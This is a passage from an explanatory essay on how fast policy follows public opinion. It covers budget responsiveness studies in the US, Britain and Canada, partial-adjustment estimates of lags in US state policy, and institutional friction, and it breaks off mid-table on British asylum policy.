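A positive b₁ also doesn't prove that politicians were following the polls. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan could have persuaded voters and members of Congress separately that the country needed more weapons. Soroka and Wlezien accept this and claim only that policy responds to opinion in a statistical sense. The order of events makes it unlikely that politicians simply talked the public into what they were about to do. If they had, demand should also stay high after spending rises, but it falls.

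### Social spending, Britain and Canada

Soroka and Wlezien applied the same equation to six areas of American spending between 1976 and 2001. Opinion had a reliable effect in five of them. The last column below divides the extra spending in each area by that area's average budget.

| Area | Extra spending after a 10-point rise in net support (billions of 1996 dollars) | Share of average budget |
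|---|---|---|
| Defence | 4.7 | 1.5% |
| Health | 5.5 | 7.6% |
| Welfare | 3.8 | 3.8% |
| Education | 1.7 | 4.2% |
| Environment | 1.2 | 5.6% |
| Big cities | 0.5 (not reliable) | 4.1% |

Defence comes last as a share of its budget, but demand for defence spending swings two or three times as widely as demand in most other areas, so a 10-point change is small for defence. The defence figure is less than half the 3.5% in Wlezien's earlier equation. The years and details differ, but one likely reason for the gap is that he measured appropriations, while this table shows outlays, which take longer to change.

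The result for defence outlays depends on whether the equation includes the national debt. With debt included, the effect of opinion fell from 0.47 billion dollars per point to 0.09, too small to distinguish from zero. Soroka and Wlezien dropped debt because it overlapped heavily with party control and appeared to *raise* domestic spending, which made no sense to them. For defence, however, debt had the negative effect they had expected, and the equation fitted better with it. The result for appropriations is more robust. Even with debt included, the effect was 0.59 billion dollars per point, about three and a half times its standard error.

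Soroka and Wlezien split net support for spending in each area into a part shared with the other areas and a part unique to it. Welfare and health budgets seemed to follow demand for those programmes in particular, while in education and the environment politicians responded only to demand for social spending in general. A one-point rise in the shared part raised environmental spending by 138 million dollars, while the same rise in the unique part raised it by 30 million, which was not statistically significant. A campaign that makes people care more about rivers, without making them want more social spending in general, might therefore bring little extra money for rivers. The public's reactions to social spending followed much the same pattern.

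The British data cover 18 years between 1978 and 1996. A 22-point rise in net support for defence raised spending by 3.6% of the average budget, close to the 3.1% that Soroka and Wlezien report for a similar rise in the United States. Of the domestic areas they tested separately, only health spending responded reliably. When they added health, education and transport together, the response was much clearer and larger than the sum of the three separate responses. They infer that British ministers notice when people want more from public services, then choose which service gets the money.

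The Canadian series are shorter still, with 13 to 17 yearly changes. Welfare and health spending followed opinion, while the response in defence spending fell just short of statistical significance. Spending on education, the environment and transport showed no reliable response. Soroka and Wlezien attribute much of the variation between countries to how each divides power, but three countries are too few to test that properly.

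### What a one-year lag means

All these equations relate spending in one fiscal year to opinion in the year before. For several reasons, this does not show that governments take a year to do what people want.

Researchers chose the one-year lag to match the budget calendar. For example, the equation pairs the American budget for fiscal 1985 with a poll from spring 1984, only about six months before Congress settled most of that budget.

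The president acts earlier and relies on older information. Budget requests go to Congress before the spring survey, so they could not be expected to respond to the opinion it recorded, and in *Dynamics of Representation*, Wlezien found that they did not. But they also did not respond to opinion the previous December, when a poll would already have shown most of the same shift.

The timing is less precise in the later American data. The General Social Survey ran only every other year after 1994, and Soroka and Wlezien filled the gaps by drawing a straight line between polls. Their 1995 figure is therefore partly based on a 1996 poll, taken after Congress had made the decision the figure is meant to predict.

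Most importantly, the lag is only the time until policy first responds, and that first response may be small. Suppose two governments each start 20 units short of what the public wants. One closes half of the remaining gap each year, and the other closes a twentieth. After a year, the first has added 10 units and the second has added 1. The second would need about 14 years to close half the gap. Both fit an equation with a one-year lag, and only b₁ distinguishes them.

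Legislatures also set budgets every year, whereas a chemicals law can stay unchanged for decades if Congress does nothing. A one-year lag is therefore probably close to the shortest possible in ordinary democratic politics, and a poor guide to how soon a legislature will regulate something for the first time.

### Mood and major laws

Legislation gives a better idea of how long new rules take. In *Public Opinion and Policy Making*, a chapter of *The Macro Polity*, Erikson, Mackuen and Stimson (2001) try to explain the direction of American policy with the public's policy mood. They argue that the public can steer policy even though most voters pay little attention to it, because the informed minority moves the average and mood helps decide who wins elections.

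The book covered the years up to 1996, and Erikson later extended the analysis through George W. Bush's presidency. Mood and the laws index match only roughly when compared Congress by Congress. The relationship is much clearer when mood in one presidential term is compared with laws in the next, such as mood in Bill Clinton's second term with laws from Bush's first. Erikson estimates that each one-point shift in mood eventually produces about three major laws. A five-point shift would then produce about fifteen, equal to the net liberal output of three average Congresses.

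Erikson used a four-year delay to display the relationship, but that figure is not very precise. He averaged mood and laws over four-year terms, so the actual gap between an opinion and a law could be anything from a few weeks (late 2000 to early 2001) to almost eight years (early 1997 to late 2004). The comparison also covers only thirteen terms. The estimate of three laws per point doesn't specify how long the laws take to pass, and Erikson says only that the response "can take years" and competes with other claims on legislators' attention. Still, because so many bills never reach a vote, a typical delay of several years is more plausible for major laws than a delay of about six months, as for budgets.

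Bush's presidency is an exception. Laws became more conservative than expected from the public's mood, and demand for liberal policy grew. Erikson thinks this contributed heavily to Barack Obama's victory in 2008. If so, the correction took eight years and a change of president.

Gilens quotes research on policy mood as finding "nearly a one-to-one translation of preferences into policy". This is a far stronger result than Monroe's, and much of the difference comes from what each measured. Mood averages over many issues, so failures on particular ones can cancel out. If Congress passes a popular health law but ignores equally popular demands for cleaner air, policy as a whole may still move about as far left as the public did. Studies of single issues are more useful to someone who cares mainly about air pollution.

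### Elections, or the fear of them

The budget equation partly separates anticipation, in which officials adjust before an election, from selection, in which voters replace them. The coefficient b₁ measures anticipation because it is the effect of opinion with party control held constant. For selection to work, opinion has to change who wins and the winners have to make different policy. The coefficient on party, b₂, measures only the second step.

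Wlezien's defence estimates show how anticipation and selection might combine. A 10-point rise in net support raises appropriations by 3.5% a year whoever is president. If, hypothetically, it also raised the Republican candidate's chance of winning from 50% to 60%, selection would add one-tenth of the 10.26-point party effect, or about 1% a year on average, starting with the first budget after the election. Anticipation would be faster and larger, though selection could have the larger effect if opinion influenced the vote much more strongly.

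There is good evidence for both steps of selection. On the first, Erikson reports that mood, the balance of Democrats and Republicans among voters, and the ideological position of the party platforms together explained 95% of the variation in presidential votes from 1952 to 1996. With only twelve elections, three variables could fit closely partly by luck, and the figure dropped to 70% when he extended the series to 2008, though all three still mattered. On the second, Soroka and Wlezien estimate that, with public opinion held constant, the annual change in defence spending was about $12 billion lower under Democratic presidents than under Republicans, while the annual change in welfare spending was about $7.5 billion higher.

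Selection can also bring policy closer to the public suddenly. Michael Herron, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, and a co-author used roll-call votes and survey answers to place American voters, members of Congress and the president on a single ideological scale. The median voter was not well represented just before the 2006 midterm elections, but afterwards the median members of both the House and the Senate were very close to that voter. Control of a chamber can change without a large swing. In 2010, Republicans won back the House after the national vote moved by 8 points, or about one voter in twelve.

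But voters often choose a party for reasons unrelated to its policies. Erikson finds that party loyalties change with presidents' performance, especially on the economy, and are almost uncorrelated with mood. A recession can therefore put a conservative party in power just as the public is becoming more liberal. The election then moves policy in the opposite direction from public opinion, and voters may have to wait until the next one to correct it.

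Anticipation is harder to observe because researchers infer it from the effect opinion still has after they account for party. Both Erikson's analysis of laws and the budget studies find such an effect, but individual politicians may not have changed their minds. If party leaders see public concern about drug prices and schedule a vote on a bill that already had enough support to pass, policy responds without any legislator changing their view. This kind of response can be faster, since putting a bill on the agenda takes less time than persuading or replacing a majority.

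Matsusaka (2025) compares the two explanations among individual legislators, using laws that opponents later challenged by referendum. The referendum shows what voters thought of the same law their representatives had voted on, so he doesn't have to infer their views from a poll on a similar subject. People tend to challenge laws that they think legislators got wrong, so Matsusaka treats the congruence he finds as a minimum for laws in general. Other recent work has moved from the national government to the American states, where Caughey and Warshaw could follow many governments at once instead of a single short series.

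The balance between selection and anticipation also depends on the institution. Stimson and colleagues built separate measures of policy for the House, the Senate, the presidency and the Supreme Court, and found that all four followed public opinion. They differed in how strongly they responded and how the response came about, broadly as one would expect from the Constitution. The House responded mostly through anticipation, the Senate mostly through turnover, and the presidency through both.

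House members face voters every two years, so they have good reason to watch opinion constantly, and those who do this well are hard to vote out. Senators serve six years, and about a third of seats come up at each election, so after a sudden shift in opinion, voters wait an average of three years to vote on a given seat. Supreme Court justices serve for life and never face voters. Some may take account of public opinion anyway, but to change the Court's decisions by changing its members, voters have to elect a president and a Senate willing to appoint different justices, then wait for a vacancy and the right case.

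## Turning an estimate into a lag in years

The budget studies show when spending starts to follow opinion, but not how long it takes to catch up. To work that out, researchers need to know how much of each year's policy carries over from the year before. A government that rewrote all its laws every year could follow opinion almost at once, but governments keep nearly all their existing policy and change a little each year. Even one that always moves toward what the public wants may therefore take decades to get there.

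### The partial-adjustment model

The *partial-adjustment model* puts this carry-over into an equation:

P(t) = ρP(t−1) + βO(t−1)

P(t) is policy in year t and O(t−1) is public opinion the year before, both measured from their starting levels. ρ (rho), which lies between 0 and 1, is the share of last year's policy that carries over, and β (beta) is the effect of opinion in a single year. O is what people want in absolute terms, so it is closer to the preferred level, P*, than to the relative preference, R, that the budget studies use.

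Suppose opinion shifts by one unit and stays there. Policy rises by β in the first year. In the second year a share ρ of that rise carries over and opinion adds another β, for a total of β(1 + ρ). After n years the total is:

β(1 + ρ + ρ² + … + ρⁿ⁻¹) = β(1 − ρⁿ)/(1 − ρ)

As the years pass, ρⁿ shrinks towards zero, which leaves a long-run effect of β/(1 − ρ). Dividing the effect after n years by the long-run effect gives the share that has arrived:

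share after n years = 1 − ρⁿ

The *half-response time* is the number of years until half of the eventual policy effect has occurred. Setting the share to one half and solving for n gives:

half-response time = ln(0.5)/ln(ρ)

The same model describes a government that closes a fixed fraction of a gap each year. Subtracting P(t−1) from both sides of the first equation gives:

P(t) − P(t−1) = (1 − ρ) × [βO(t−1)/(1 − ρ) − P(t−1)]

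The term in brackets is the gap between current policy and the level it is heading for, and the government closes a fraction 1 − ρ of that gap each year. In the first defence example, the government closed half the gap each year, so ρ was 0.5 and the half-response time was one year.

β does not appear in the formula for the half-response time, so a fast response can still be a small one. Take two governments that both have a ρ of 0.5, one with a β of 0.5 and the other with a β of 0.05. Each completes half of its response in a year, but the first eventually moves policy by a full unit and the second by a tenth of a unit. "Half" means half of what the government will ever do, which may be much less than people asked for.

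When ρ is close to 1, a small change in it makes a large difference to the number of years:

| ρ | Share of the gap closed each year | Years to half response | Years to 95% response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% | 1.0 | 4.3 |
| 0.75 | 25% | 2.4 | 10.4 |
| 0.90 | 10% | 6.6 | 28 |
| 0.935 | 6.5% | 10.3 | 45 |
| 0.96 | 4% | 17 | 73 |
| 0.98 | 2% | 34 | 148 |

### Eight decades of policy in the American states

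A slow response is hard to tell from a weak one in a short data series from one country. In *Policy Preferences and Policy Change*, Caughey and Warshaw (2017) followed all the US states from 1936 to 2014 and asked whether states whose publics became more liberal later adopted more liberal policies.

To measure opinion, Caughey and Warshaw pooled about 1.5 million people's answers to poll questions on more than 300 policy issues, according to MIT News' *People power*. That averages only about 380 people per state per year, and small states had far fewer, so they used a statistical model that makes up for sparse data by drawing on neighbouring years and similar groups of people. To measure policy, they combined data on 148 policies into a yearly score of how liberal each state's policies were. They kept economic issues, such as taxes, labour law, social benefits and environmental rules, separate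 from social ones, such as abortion, gay rights, women's rights and religion.

On social policy, they estimated ρ at 0.935. States closed about 6.5% of the remaining gap each year, which means that the effect of a lasting shift in opinion arrives on this schedule:

| Years after the shift | Share of the eventual effect |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6.5% |
| 2 | 13% |
| 4 | 24% |
| 10 | 49% |
| 20 | 74% |
| 45 | 95% |

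Half of the effect arrives in just over ten years. If opinion shifts as a governor takes office, about three-quarters of the response is still to come at the end of a four-year term. For campaigners to get that full effect within four years, opinion would have to shift about 4.2 times as far (1 divided by 0.236), assuming that states respond proportionally to such a large shift.

A temporary shift in opinion changes policy much less. If opinion moves for four years and then returns to where it began, policy makes 24% of the long-run change before it starts to drift back. Ten years later, 12% of the long-run change remains. The full long-run figure applies only if people keep wanting the new policy for decades.

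Opinion also predicted later changes in economic policy, but less strongly. MIT News quotes Caughey and Warshaw's explanation that states have "less policymaking discretion on economic issues", presumably because so much taxation and regulation is federal. The weaker effect is not necessarily slower, since its size depends on β as well as ρ. But the ten-year figure is for social policy, and most rules for an industry would count as economic.

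The estimate of 0.935 comes from the final manuscript, dated June 2017, in MIT's repository. The published abstract describes the same gradual build-up but doesn't give a rate. The published article is also worded a little more cautiously than the manuscript. For example, the manuscript called responsiveness significantly smaller before 1972, whereas the article says it "appears to be stronger after 1972".

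The ten-year figure is also approximate for a statistical reason. Regressions that compare each state with its own long-run average tend to underestimate ρ, a bias that the economist Stephen Nickell described in 1981. His approximation gives an underestimate of about 0.025 for a series of this length. If the estimate were too low by that full amount, the true ρ would be about 0.96 and the half-response time about 17 years.

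The policy score may create an error in the other direction. It comes from what Caughey, in *Research*, calls a dynamic latent-variable model, which links each year's score to the one before. This link helps when records are missing, but it could make policy look steadier than it was and the estimate of ρ too large. If the true ρ were 0.90, the half-response time would be under seven years. A range of about 7 to 17 years is therefore safer than a single figure, and even the low end is longer than one term in office.

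### When the public keeps moving

All these figures rest on the assumption that opinion shifts once and then stays put. Opinion often keeps shifting, as it did for decades on equal rights, and policy then stays behind for as long as opinion keeps moving.

Let T be the level that policy is heading for, and suppose it rises by g units every year, so that T(t) = gt. The government closes a fraction 1 − ρ of the gap each year:

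P(t) = ρP(t−1) + (1 − ρ)T(t−1)

After a while policy rises as fast as the target but stays a fixed number of years, L, behind it, so P(t) = g(t − L). Substituting this into the equation and dividing by g gives:

t − L = ρ(t − 1 − L) + (1 − ρ)(t − 1)

The right-hand side simplifies to t − 1 − ρL. Therefore L(1 − ρ) = 1, and:

L = 1/(1 − ρ)

With a ρ of 0.935, policy settles about 15 years behind opinion. Half of the response to a single shift in opinion arrives within about 10 years, but a few very late changes raise the average lag to about 15.

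If people want two more units of some protection every year, the gap between what they want and what they have grows to about 31 units and stays there. The government is then adding two units a year, which matches the yearly rise in demand, but polls keep showing the same large unmet demand. A pollster could easily conclude that politicians were ignoring the public. With a ρ of 0.5, the gap would also level off, but at only 4 units.

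The gap builds up over time, so the early years can look better than they are. Suppose policy and preference start equal. After 4 years of rising demand, policy is 3.6 years behind, so it has barely moved. After 10 years it is 7.5 years behind, at the level the public wanted 2.5 years after the start.

Demand that grows by a percentage, instead of a fixed amount, leaves policy even worse off. If the preferred level grows at a rate r, the same substitution shows that policy settles at a fixed fraction of it:

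P/T = (1 − ρ)/(1 + r − ρ)

If the level of policy people want grows 10% a year, actual policy settles at 39% of that level, and the absolute gap grows without limit. If the preferred level doubled every year, policy would settle at about 6% of it. Nobody has observed public demand doubling every year for long, but the need for rules could grow that fast when a technology such as AI does.

### How policy moves when the same party stays in power

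Caughey and Warshaw also tested how much of the response comes through selection. They found that changes in party control appear to account for only a fraction of the response, and they attribute much of the rest to anticipation, which they call adaptation.

Which party wins affects policy. *Incremental Democracy* (Caughey, Warshaw and Xu, 2017) compared places where Democrats narrowly won with places where they narrowly lost, since the winner of a close election is nearly a matter of luck. Democratic victories led to more liberal policy throughout the period, and the effect has roughly doubled in recent decades, but it is still small compared with the differences between states. In a 2023 Niskanen Center podcast interview, *Can state politicians be held accountable to the public?*, Warshaw says that Democrats who won Idaho would not instantly make its policies like Vermont's.

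Shifts in opinion, however, have little effect on which party wins, because when a state's voters move left, both parties tend to move with them. Warshaw thinks Democrats won full control of Michigan in 2022 mostly because of a good national climate for the party and the end of heavily gerrymandered district maps, and much less because the state's voters had become more liberal. The new majority then passed an unusually large amount of legislation, perhaps the most of any state in a two-year period. Generalizing from Michigan would therefore greatly overstate how much elections usually change policy.

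Virginia is more typical of what Caughey and Warshaw found. The Affordable Care Act invited states to expand Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, and Republicans in Virginia's legislature resisted for years. In 2017 Democrats gained many seats but fell just short of a majority. The legislature, still under Republican control, then approved the expansion. Warshaw thinks Republicans took the result as a sign of how voters' opinions were changing.

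Steven Rogers, a political scientist at St. Louis University who appears in the same podcast, doubts that state legislators have much to fear. From 2001 to 2020, about 35% of those seeking re-election faced no challenger in either the primary or the general election. Only about 11% of voters can recall their state representative's name. Rogers compares legislators to drivers who slow down for a speed trap, and worries that they will speed up once they realise nobody is watching.

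Warshaw agrees that the electoral penalty for an extreme legislator is small, at one to three percentage points, but thinks it may be enough to produce a small response each year. He adds that voters hold governors more accountable than legislators, and governors drive a large part of state policy. This is plausible and would help explain why policy responds so slowly.

The case for anticipation has another gap, because a test based on party control does not detect turnover within a party. If a moderate Republican replaces a retiring conservative one, voters have chosen a different official, but the seat stays Republican and the response looks like adaptation. Some of the response that Caughey and Warshaw attribute to incumbents may therefore have required an election.

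The electoral calendar matters less to a lag estimate than it seems to, because policy can move in years when no majority changes hands and usually moves only a little further when one does.

### Reforms that made no visible difference

Knowing which institutions have a lower ρ would be useful because other governments could copy them. Caughey and Warshaw looked at several and found almost nothing. Neither states where citizens can put laws on the ballot nor states with stricter rules on campaign money appeared to follow opinion more closely than others.

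More surprisingly, the increase in policy's responsiveness to public opinion after the early 1970s was larger outside the South than in it, especially on economic issues. One would expect a larger increase in the South, because federal action in the 1960s ended poll taxes and brought large numbers of Black Southerners onto the electoral rolls. Caughey and Warshaw call the result puzzling and ask for more research.

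These null results are weaker evidence than they sound, because states seldom change their institutions and a modest effect would be hard to detect among fifty states. The increase in responsiveness over time is also hard to convert into a lag in years, because policy may now respond faster (a lower ρ) or just more strongly (a higher β). If it responds faster, an estimate averaged over the whole period since 1936 could overstate today's lag.

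### Policies that match the majority 60% of the time

Caughey and Warshaw's 2022 book, *Dynamic Democracy*, extends the argument from responsiveness to congruence. Across 72 issue areas, state policy agreed with the majority about 60% of the time, not much better than chance. Rogers cites 59% from their work, with congruence rising by about 3 points a decade. At that pace, reaching 75% would take more than fifty years.

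Slow adjustment would produce this pattern even if governments never deliberately defied the public. New issues keep arising, and policy on each one starts from the old law. Caughey gives the example of a majority that wants a $15 minimum wage when the actual minimum is $7. He told MIT News that policy then gradually comes to match public opinion, and that pollsters often stop asking once it has. Surveys therefore include too many unsettled disputes, and the true rate of agreement across all policies is probably higher than 60%.

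The book does find that one institution matters, which is partisan gerrymandering. Drawing district boundaries to favour one party reduces the threat of losing office and makes policy match opinion less well. The book also reports "electoral balancing", in which a party that narrowly wins a governorship or a legislative chamber tends to lose votes at the next election. This should pull policy back towards the middle. But Kriner's 2024 review of the book points out that parties that changed policy a lot lose no more votes than parties that changed it a little. If voters were reacting to policy, we would expect bigger changes to lose more votes, so voters may simply dislike having one party in charge.

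### An average is not a waiting time

The policy score combines 148 policies, so it can rise smoothly even though each law in it passes all at once or not at all. A half-response time of ten years therefore describes the combined score, not the time a popular bill takes to pass.

Suppose the public comes to want twenty new laws in the same year. A state that passes two or three of them within two years, ten within ten years and the nineteenth in year 45 fits the estimate well. This is about what would happen if every law had the same 6.5% chance of passing each year, which would make the typical wait ten years. The curve can't be used to predict whether a particular law will pass early or late. Real laws don't have equal chances, so their waits probably vary even more.

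The lag for a single policy can vary widely between states, as it did with Medicaid expansion. Some states expanded the programme as soon as federal money became available in 2014, while North Carolina did not approve expansion until 2023. Several others still had not done so when Warshaw gave his interview that year, although he says the policy had become more popular, particularly in Republican states.

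Individual laws also last longer than the model would suggest. In the partial-adjustment equation, a policy change that opinion does not support fades at the same rate as a new demand takes effect, so half of it should be gone in about ten years. *How long do policy changes matter?*, a study posted on the Effective Altruism Forum that follows policies decided by referendum, finds a half-life of about 50 years. The two results can both be right, because a state whose laws are more liberal than its voters can drift back by making more conservative choices on other questions, without repealing anything. But someone who cares about one law should expect it to change much more slowly than the state's laws do on average.

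Caughey and Warshaw's estimate is also limited because it removes national trends, so it only compares states with one another. If Ohio becomes more liberal than its neighbours, the estimate describes how fast Ohio's laws become more liberal than theirs. It excludes any movement that happens when every state moves left together and every legislature responds together. If a frightening accident changed opinion across the whole country in a month, legislatures might respond much faster or much more slowly than the estimate implies.

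State legislatures can also copy laws that already work in other states, while Congress often has to write the first version. Like the budget studies, the ten-year figure leaves out the time people took to notice the problem and perhaps much of the implementation lag.

### Comparing the studies

Some researchers say policy follows opinion within a year and others say it takes decades, but they may be looking at different parts of the same process. The table below therefore separates the first response, the half response (50% of the eventual effect) and the near-full response (95%).

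Only the state study directly estimates how long half of the response and nearly all of it take, through its estimate of ρ. For defence, Wlezien's two equations together give a rough speed. A 10-point rise in net support raised appropriations by 3.5%, and a 3.5% rise in appropriations lowered net support by about 9.5 points, so a single budget removed nearly all of the extra demand. People may stop asking for more before spending reaches the level they want, so these times could be too short.

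| Study | Policy | First response | Half response | Near-full response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wlezien | US defence appropriations | Next budget, about six months after the poll | Within the first budget (rough) | One or two budgets (rough) |
| Soroka and Wlezien | Defence and social spending in three countries | Next fiscal year, where there was a response | Not estimated | Not estimated |
| Page and Shapiro | 357 shifts in American opinion | Within a year of the last poll in 43% of cases | Not estimated | Not estimated |
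| Erikson | Major federal laws | Next presidential term, so anything from weeks to almost eight years | Not estimated | Not estimated |
| Caughey and Warshaw | Social policy in the American states | One year, by the design of the model | Just over 10 years | About 45 years |

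## What makes the response faster or slower

Measured response times range from one budget cycle, for American defence, to decades, for social policy in the states. Part of this range arises because researchers measured different things, but governments also act sooner on some issues than on others. The speed depends on how much voters care, how a country divides power and how many steps lie between a proposal and a binding rule. It also depends on whether officials already have the legal power to act, which may matter most.

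### How much voters care

Politicians risk little by ignoring the public on an issue that few voters care about. Soroka and Wlezien's formula multiplies the public's relative preference by a salience score between 0 and 1, so it can be used to estimate roughly how much low salience could slow the response. If a government closes half of the remaining gap between policy and what the public wants each year at full salience, it closes a tenth at a salience of 0.2, and the half-response time rises from one year to 6.6.

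Salience is hard to measure. Researchers usually count how many people name an issue when pollsters ask for the most important problem facing the country. Wlezien (2003), in *On the Salience of Political Issues*, argues that the answers combine how much people care about an issue with how badly it is going. Someone may care deeply about national security and still not call it a problem in peacetime. Wlezien multiplies the two, so on scales from 0 to 1, an issue that people care about a great deal (0.9) but that is going well (0.1) gets the same score, 0.09, as one that hardly matters to anyone (0.1) but is going terribly (0.9).

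The answers also depend on what else is happening. In Gallup polls from 1973 to 2000, a ten-point worsening in an index of leading economic indicators raised the share of people naming an economic problem by about 14 points. Mentions of foreign affairs fell by 5 points, and mentions of everything else by nearly 10. The state of the economy and Americans' dislike of Russia together explained 61% of the variation in mentions of defence. A recession can therefore push an issue down the list even if people care about it as much as before.

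Wlezien then tested whether the defence budget followed opinion more closely in years when more people named defence as a problem. He detected no such pattern in the data from 1973 to 1994. When he removed the part of opinion that the economy and Russia could explain, the budget did seem to follow opinion more closely in years when more people named defence, but the evidence was borderline (p = 0.07 on a one-tailed test). The public's reaction to defence spending was no stronger in those years on either measure of opinion.

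This was a weak test, with only about twenty yearly observations and a salience measure that still contained sampling error. Defence may also be a poor issue to test, because Americans seem to have cared about it throughout. Wlezien suspects that some issues consistently matter more to people than others, and that what changes is mostly how badly they are going. If so, salience is more useful for comparing issues than for predicting when a government will act on one of them.

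Hartland (2023), in *Salience, preference, and asylum outcomes in Germany and the UK, 2002–2019*, used quarterly data and found a clearer effect on the recognition rate, the percentage of asylum decisions that grant some form of protection. When salience, the share of people naming immigration as the most important problem, rose by 1 point in Germany, the recognition rate rose by about 0.3 points in the next quarter, or about 116 extra grants. In the UK, a 1-point rise in salience lowered the rate by 0.19 points, or about 19 grants.

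Hartland explains the opposite signs by arguing that salience amplifies whatever people already want, and that high salience coincided with fairly open attitudes to immigration in Germany and restrictive ones in the UK. The share of people with open attitudes had no reliable effect by itself in either country. When Hartland tested for amplification by multiplying salience by attitudes, the effect was borderline in Germany and absent in the UK, so this explanation has weaker support than the finding that salience matters.

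A three-month response is extremely fast for a government. It was possible because caseworkers were applying existing rules and nobody had to pass a law. It may have led to mistakes. British tribunals overturned about 5,000 of the 12,000 asylum decisions they ruled on in 2016, and successful appeals tended to rise about nine months after salience and restrictive attitudes rose together. This suggests officials under public pressure refused some people who had a right to stay.

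### Federalism, cabinets and coalitions

Soroka and Wlezien expect federalism to make it harder for the public to tell what each government is doing. If several governments make policy in the same area, a voter who sees a new clinic may not know which of them paid for it. This would explain why Canadians' demand for federal welfare spending also reacts to provincial budgets, as Wlezien and Soroka (2010) found in *Federalism and Public Responsiveness to Policy*.

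Suppose Canadians want 100 units of welfare spending, and Ottawa and the provinces supply 40 each, so polls show a shortfall of 20. If both levels of government each add 20, spending overshoots to 120, but if each waits for the other, it stays at 80. When responsibility is split, politicians at either level also get less credit for doing what people asked, so they have less reason to do it.

Soroka and Wlezien's second expectation is that policy will stay closer to public opinion between elections when the legislature is separate from the executive. In a parliamentary system, the cabinet writes most legislation, and its own party usually votes for it. If the cabinet drifts away from public opinion, members of parliament can bring it down, but they can't easily correct it on one issue. The US Congress, by contrast, can rewrite a president's budget every year without removing the president.

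Parliamentary governments may plausibly respond faster, since a cabinet with a secure majority can act quickly once it decides to. In Soroka and Wlezien's own defence figures, spending responded about as strongly in Britain as in the United States.

In *Political Institutions and the Opinion–Policy Link*, Wlezien and Soroka (2012) tested more countries by matching people's spending preferences with spending data from the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. The preferences came from the International Social Survey Programme, which asks the same questions in many countries. The results suggest that federalism especially affects how clearly people can see what government has done. But the survey repeats its spending questions only every five to ten years, so it is much better for comparing the strength of responses than for timing them.

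Maedgen and Wlezien (2024) report in *Institutional Friction and Policy Responsiveness* that, as expected, dividing power between the executive and the legislature appears to make policy more responsive between elections. They also find that electoral systems that produce coalition governments tend to make it less responsive. One likely reason is that coalition parties negotiate a programme when they take office, and any of them can object to changing it later. Requiring more people to agree can therefore make policy more or less responsive, depending on whether those people want to correct policy or protect an existing agreement.

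In *Dynamic Agenda Representation in Comparative Perspective*, Bevan and Jennings (2013) compared the United States, Britain, Denmark, Canada, Spain and the Netherlands, and found that national governments responded more to the public in countries that divide power between levels of government. This seems to contradict the pessimistic view of federalism, but they measured priorities, meaning whether governments took up the subjects people worried about. A government can talk about welfare more often without spending more on it. Federalism could make governments quicker to take up a subject while making it harder for voters to judge what governments then do about it.

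With six countries, it is also hard to separate the effect of federalism from the other differences between countries such as Canada and Denmark. Caughey and Warshaw's mostly null results for institutions within the United States are another reason not to adjust an estimated lag much on these grounds alone.

### Speeches respond more than laws

Bevan and Jennings also compared stages of policymaking within each country and found that governments' speeches about their plans followed the public's priorities more closely than legislation did. They attribute this to *friction*, meaning everything that makes it hard to turn a concern into a decision. A president can add a paragraph to a speech in an afternoon, but a federal law needs a majority in the House, usually 60 votes in the Senate, and the president's signature.

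Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006), in *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, divide friction into two kinds. Policymakers first have to notice a problem, pay attention to it, agree on what sort of problem it is and think of a solution. They then have to get the solution through rules that mostly protect existing policy. Each step can stop or delay a proposal. In American data, congressional hearings, newspaper coverage and the introduction of bills changed more smoothly from year to year than laws and budgets did.

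Speeches and hearings are weak evidence of how quickly a government is responding, because they show only that an issue has reached the agenda. The steps with the most friction come later.

### Long pauses and sudden jumps

Friction also changes the pattern of the response. Jones and Baumgartner describe policy as a *punctuated equilibrium*, with long periods of little change followed by large, sudden changes. They attribute this to limited attention. A government has thousands of policies, but the president and Congress can deal with only a few at a time. They leave the rest to specialists in committees, agencies and interest groups, who make small adjustments and tend to resist large ones.

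Specialists occasionally lose control of a policy, as happened with American nuclear power. It was fairly uncontroversial while people associated it with economic progress and technical expertise. Then opponents got people to think about danger and environmental damage instead, and new groups and politicians became involved. At such times, attention attracts more attention. This is positive feedback, in which a small change leads to bigger ones, whereas a thermostat uses negative feedback to damp changes down.

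Federal crime policy followed the same pattern. In the late 1960s, press coverage of crime, public concern about it and congressional hearings on it rose together. Congress passed a major crime law in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. Baumgartner and colleagues say they can't tell whether coverage, concern or hearings came first, because each reinforced the others. Either a disaster or a series of smaller problems that build up over years can set off a burst like this.

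To check whether the pattern is general, they looked at yearly changes in 60 categories of the US federal budget from 1947 to 2003. If budgets adjusted smoothly to changing conditions, the changes should roughly follow a bell curve. They found far more tiny changes than that, fewer moderate ones and more very large ones. Other researchers have found the same pattern in Britain, Denmark, Germany, France and Belgium, so the American constitution can't be the only cause. Some jumps must reflect real shocks, such as wars. But hearings and news coverage jump less than budgets do, which suggests that government institutions add to the unevenness.

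A simple model shows how friction could produce both the pause and the jump. Suppose policy starts at the level people want, and their preferred level then rises by 5 units a year. The government ignores the gap until the pressure, the running sum of each year's gap, passes 60. It then closes the whole gap at once.

| Year | Gap | Accumulated pressure | Change in policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
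| 2 | 10 | 15 | 0 |
| 3 | 15 | 30 | 0 |
| 4 | 20 | 50 | 0 |
| 5 | 25 | 75 | +25 |

Over the five years, policy rises by an average of 5 units a year, exactly as fast as people want, but the government does nothing for four of those years. More friction makes the wait longer and the eventual change bigger. If friction doubles, so that the pressure has to pass 120, the government waits until year 7 and then raises policy by 35 units.

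Sudden jumps are another reason not to use an average lag to forecast a single issue. It is more useful to estimate separately how likely the issue is to get serious attention in the next few years and how long the government would take to act once it did. The first is very hard to estimate. Baumgartner and colleagues concede that their theory can't predict when a burst will come or how it will end.

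A short burst of public attention may have a lasting effect, because the agencies and rules that a government creates during it usually stay in place after attention moves on. It therefore matters less if demand fades soon after a law passes, provided the law puts someone in charge of enforcing it.

### Asylum policy in Britain

British asylum policy is an example of a government responding quickly through administration. In *The Public Thermostat, Political Responsiveness and Error-Correction* (2009), Will Jennings studied it from 1994 to 2007 using an *error-correction model*. He assumed that policy and opinion have a stable long-run relationship, and estimated how much of any departure from it disappears in each period. The method works much like the partial-adjustment model. If officials corrected a fifth of the error each quarter, for example, half of it would be gone in about nine months.

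An earlier version of the work, Jennings (2007), in *At No Serious Risk?*, sets out the delays for each part of the system between 1994 and 2004. He measured public concern by the percentage of people who named immigration or race relations among the important issues facing Britain. After concern rose by 1 percentage point, the following changes occurred:

| Part of the asylum system | Change | Delay |
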